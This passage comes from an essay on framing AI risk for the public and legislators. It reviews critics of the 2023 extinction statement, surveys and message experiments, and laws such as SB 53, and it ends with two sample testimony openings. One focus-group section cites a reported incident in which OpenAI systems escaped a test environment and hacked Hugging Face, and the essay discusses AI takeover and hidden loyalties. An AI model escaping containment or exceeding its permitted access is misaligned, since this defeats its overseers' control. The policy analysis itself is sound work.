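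Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied on the day the statement came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought that "risks from AI" implied a rogue machine and left out people who use AI recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help will be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They added that the greatest risks from past technologies came from people who used them to gather power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who had signed the statement were in the best position to do the same with AI.

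The argument about timing is strong for weapons, because AI only has to supply the expertise that a malicious person lacks. It is weaker for permanent control of the world, because a would-be ruler whose AI systems can't yet replace soldiers and workers still depends on other people. Lasting elite rule may therefore require AI about as capable as an AI takeover would. Lazar and his co-authors give good reasons to expect abuses of power soon, but they don't claim that any would be permanent.

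Four AI researchers (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) made a similar case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" but consider mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI a real possibility. One species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI, which depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. Only a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, would end that dependence, and people would have many chances to intervene while one was being built.

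This reasoning assumes that people would use those chances. If they would, they should also be fairly safe from permanent elite rule, because a ruler who wanted to do without workers would need the same automated economy. But Richards and colleagues describe surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments as existing risks, and they worry that rules written for rogue AI could make other problems worse. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation but make monopolies harder to prevent.

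AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect society, objects to parts of both the narrow and the broad case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that extinction looks like a neutral concern because almost everyone agrees it would be bad, but that focusing on it distracts from harder political questions. They also reject calculations in which a small probability multiplied by a vast number of future people outweighs the rights of people alive now. Their priorities start with imbalances of power between companies, governments and the communities that AI affects. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against any existential threat. Including elite rule in the case for AI risk would therefore bring it closer to their view, but they would object to defending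 that inclusion with the value of distant galaxies.

These critics are a handful of people who chose to write, and most already worked on the problems they wanted to put first, so polling gives a wider view. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it might pose other risks. So most people did not find the extinction claim absurd. A broader statement might have won over a few who did, but the survey can't show how many supporters that statement would have lost.

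One argument for keeping the claim narrow is that listeners will hear it as narrow anyway. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Ord's definition includes permanent dystopias, but propose that "existential risk" should mainly mean extinction, since the public debate is mostly about that. They also describe Carlsmith's report as about disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction, although his premises don't require extinction. If philosophers writing about definitions can read a takeover argument as an extinction argument, a general audience will make that mistake more often. This is a reason to avoid the word "existential" in public, whichever outcomes the speaker has in mind.

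Swoboda and colleagues also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that the 2023 signatories included many academics and others with no company to promote. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, responds to the editors of the journal Nature, who had made the same complaint and called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering".

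Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and that they moved away from it at the 2025 AI summit in Paris after emphasising safety at the two previous meetings. The commentary approved of the change because it considered very capable AI remote, a judgment that now looks wrong. But its account of officials' attitudes in 2025 suggests that speakers were already losing credibility by raising extinction, even without making the broad case.

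### Leading with death or with the future

A related argument about messaging began among people who already agreed that AI was dangerous. In 2022, when "longtermism" was becoming a brand for that concern, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that it rarely helped to persuade anyone. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Unaligned AI arriving on those dates might kill "you and everyone you know", he wrote, so it made little sense to begin by asking people whether they cared about their descendants in the year 30,000.

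Alexander also argued that the philosophy seldom changes what anyone should do. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, then the two are equal for someone who counts only people now alive:

$$10^9 \times 0.1 = 10^{10} \times 0.01 = 10^8$$

A longtermist would prefer to prevent the war, for the sake of all the people who would otherwise never be born. But he thought that such clear-cut choices hardly ever come up, and that people who work on AI or pandemics expect to reduce the danger by much more than the tiny amounts that only a longtermist would pay for. He thought philosophers should still say what they believe, but that with everyone else it was better to argue about whether people are likely to die soon.

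Alexander's argument favors the narrowest possible case, but it is directed at appeals to the far future, not at the inclusion of other outcomes. A warning that a small group could soon hold power over you and everyone you know, with no way to remove it, is as personal and immediate as a warning of extinction. It also requires no more philosophy, since most people already object to dictatorship. A mediocre future does not meet Alexander's standard well because it need not harm anyone now alive. How well value lock-in meets it depends on whose values win. People who would live under hostile values have plenty to fear, while people who share those values may need a lot of persuading.

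MacAskill replied that supporters should try several messages and see which ones spread, because reactions are hard to predict and vary by audience. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, so that people would change course when circumstances changed. People told to eat less meat for their health, for example, may switch from beef to chicken, which requires killing many more animals. Similarly, he feared that messages about existential risk alone would miss the danger that people solve alignment and then use AI to lock in bad values, which he thought accounted for a large share of the value the future could lose.

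He also worried that once people without longtermist views understood how powerful AI might be, they might want to speed it up if they thought it could give them long and blissful lives and the chance of misalignment was small. This is a danger for a campaign that speaks only of people now alive, because their interests can favour haste, as the earlier calculation about delay showed. A warning about elite rule partly addresses this problem by giving the same people a selfish reason for caution even if they expect alignment to succeed.

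The research group Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies relevant to this exchange in 2024. It split about 2,100 American adults into groups that saw only a term, only its description, or both. In all three conditions, longtermism did worse than the other ideas and "global catastrophic risk reduction" did well. In a further study of about 1,200 British adults, people liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best. About 70% would have preferred even the next least popular idea to longtermism.

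The results support Alexander's advice to leave longtermism out of public appeals, but they also show that some labels are more popular than "existential". They support MacAskill's view that reactions are hard to predict. Forecasters on a prediction site bet on six of the comparisons, and in four the outcome they favoured failed to happen. However, the pilots measured how much people liked an idea, and people can like an idea without believing the forecast behind it. Rethink Priorities advises against relying heavily on the pilots until larger studies have tried more wordings.

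These findings matter most for the parts of the broad case that need longtermist premises. If people dislike being told that the distant future should be a key moral priority, they may well object to a speaker who calls a comfortable future catastrophic. A warning about elite rule is less likely to provoke that reaction.

### What the experiments tested

The best-designed experiments on messages about AI risk are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered studies in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each person read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that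 differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the second study, the rated impact of immediate harms did fall by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. But in the third study, with 4,800 people, it rose by 0.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other measures rose slightly or didn't change. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines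 they had read.

So people can hear about one kind of AI risk without caring less about another, which is encouraging but indirect evidence for the broad case. Nobody in these studies read about elite rule or value lock-in, or read a message that combined several dangers. The critics' prediction is also about trust in the speaker, which could fall even if concern about each danger stayed the same. The effect of reading five headlines once may not show what happens when a subject takes up a legislature's time for years.

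Another kind of test ranks messages against one another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

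This result is evidence against assuming that extinction is the strongest way to open, but the method shows only relative strength, so some theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any connection to their own experience, but they concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. None of the themes was concentrated power. The closest was inequality, which also did poorly overall but was the strongest theme among people aged 25 to 34.

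Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, comes closest to comparing the outcomes in dispute. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 dangers from 0 to 4. Authoritarian control through AI ranked third, concentration of power fifth, ceding more and more control to AI systems seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. More conservative respondents were slightly less concerned about inequality and bias, but not about the other 14 dangers.

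If people found the dangers of human power harder to believe or more partisan than the danger of uncontrollable machines, they should have ranked them lower in the survey, not higher. But many neighbouring scores are too close to rank confidently. The wording also matters, because the entry on authoritarian control described surveillance and suppression of a kind that already exists, while superintelligence was described as hypothetical. A person could be very worried about facial recognition and still think it absurd that an elite might rule forever. The survey also found that people concerned about one danger tended to be concerned about the others, which fits the idea that people who accept one part of a broad case are not put off by the rest.

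*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a discussion at Harvard University of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, whereas none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. These people had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried, but their answers suggest that a blunt extinction message can persuade people who spend an evening on it, even if messages about jobs do better in a quick survey.

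The other comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The successful script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then described a recent incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It turned to future dangers only after that: people using AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans.

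This script's case is partly broad, because it warns about humans controlling other people as well as the threat from AI itself. Engagious found it compelling to both liberal and conservative men and women. An earlier version relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. When the real incident replaced those warnings, catastrophic risks stopped sounding like fearmongering. The firm gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It also never tested the future dangers separately, so the passage about human control might have helped, had no effect, or done slight harm that the rest of the script offset.

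In the first round of focus groups, participants supported the six proposed policies, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. If that is true more widely, the success of a campaign for those measures may not depend much on which catastrophes it names.

None of these studies directly tests the effect of including these topics, but such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could give one group a narrow case, another the same text with a passage on elite rule, and a third a version that also warns of mediocre futures, then ask everyone how likely AI takeover is and how much they trust the author. Detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 people per group, or 4,700 in all, slightly fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third study. Until somebody runs this experiment, the claim that including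 these topics reduces credibility is a guess. The existing evidence counts against it for elite rule and somewhat in its favour for mediocre futures.

### What laws and public appeals name

Lawmakers have mostly avoided both the extinction argument and the broad case. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the casualties and damage a single incident could cause. New York's RAISE Act first passed the legislature with the same approach and slightly different thresholds, and the state later amended it to follow California more closely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review for governments, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction,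 separate from malicious use and from AI's wider effects on society.

Public appeals have become broader since 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI.

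| Text | What it names | Would it cover elite rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Extinction | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or evades control | Only if the path to power included such an incident |
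| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Partly, if the group used AI to manipulate the public or officials |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security, extinction | Yes, in general terms |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI systems acting on their own, mass destruction, seizure of power, economic disruption, indirect effects | Yes, under its own heading |

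The laws omit elite rule at least partly because a regulator needs a harm that it can identify, attribute to a company and measure, and a group might take power without any single incident that kills fifty people. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of the law itself or dangers to the public that arise from a catastrophic risk. An order to build a secret loyalty into an AI system may not count as either, so an employee who reported one might not be protected. Adding "concentration of power" to the definition of catastrophe would not help much, but a specific duty to test for hidden loyalties and disclose the results could.

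The 2025 statement drew signatures from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It named many outcomes plainly, which didn't prevent a broad coalition and may have helped to form one by giving each signatory something to fear. But the list was in the preamble, and people signed a demand for a ban. As Dean Ball's complaint showed, even people who accept that a danger is real may refuse to sign because they object to the policy they expect to result.

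Amodei includes AI companies among those who might seize power and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. Including them partly answers the complaint by Lazar and his co-authors that the industry leaders behind the 2023 statement had warned about machines but not about themselves. Speakers from AI companies who make the narrow case invite the same complaint, so for them, leaving out elite rule may be what damages credibility.

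### Two openings

The following two openings are for the same testimony to a legislature, using the invented forecast from earlier: a 2% chance of extinction from AI, an 8% chance of AI takeover with human survivors and a 10% chance of lasting elite rule. The narrow version might begin:

> "Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can plan and act better than people can. They do not yet know how to make sure such systems will do what we want. I think there is about a one in ten chance that we permanently lose control of them. In most of those cases, people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. In the rest, about two chances in a hundred overall, nobody survives."

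The speaker has to defend the claims that capable AI systems are likely to seek power their makers didn't intend, that governments and companies would fail to stop them, and that people could not recover control later. The speaker also has to explain why the survivors' world would be a catastrophe even if the AI systems treated people well. The hardest question will probably be who would give the systems orders if the companies succeeded, which Lazar and his co-authors raised in 2023. A speaker who has prepared only the narrow case may answer that this is a different subject, and a legislator might reasonably disagree.

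The broad version might begin:

> "Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do the work of scientists, soldiers and police. This could end in permanent disaster in two ways. We could lose control of the systems, and I put the chance of that at about 10%, including a 2% chance that nobody survives. Or the systems could obey perfectly, and the few people who command them could rule everyone else without needing our work, taxes or consent. I think that is about as likely, and I will give my evidence for each separately."

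This speaker must defend all the same claims and also the five steps from an AI lead to permanent elite rule. Much of the evidence for those steps is weaker, and there are more of them to attack. A critic who thinks the estimate for elite rule is much too high can use it to question the speaker's judgment about everything else. Opponents of inclusion fear this loss of credibility.

A speaker who opens with the broad case also has to explain to a government why the government should not be trusted with advanced AI either. A legislator who wants to put the technology under state control will take the narrow case as support for that plan but the broad case as an objection to it.

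Neither opening mentions a mediocre future. To include this risk, the speaker would have to tell legislators that a world in which their grandchildren were safe, free and comfortable could still be a disaster, and then explain what that world was missing.
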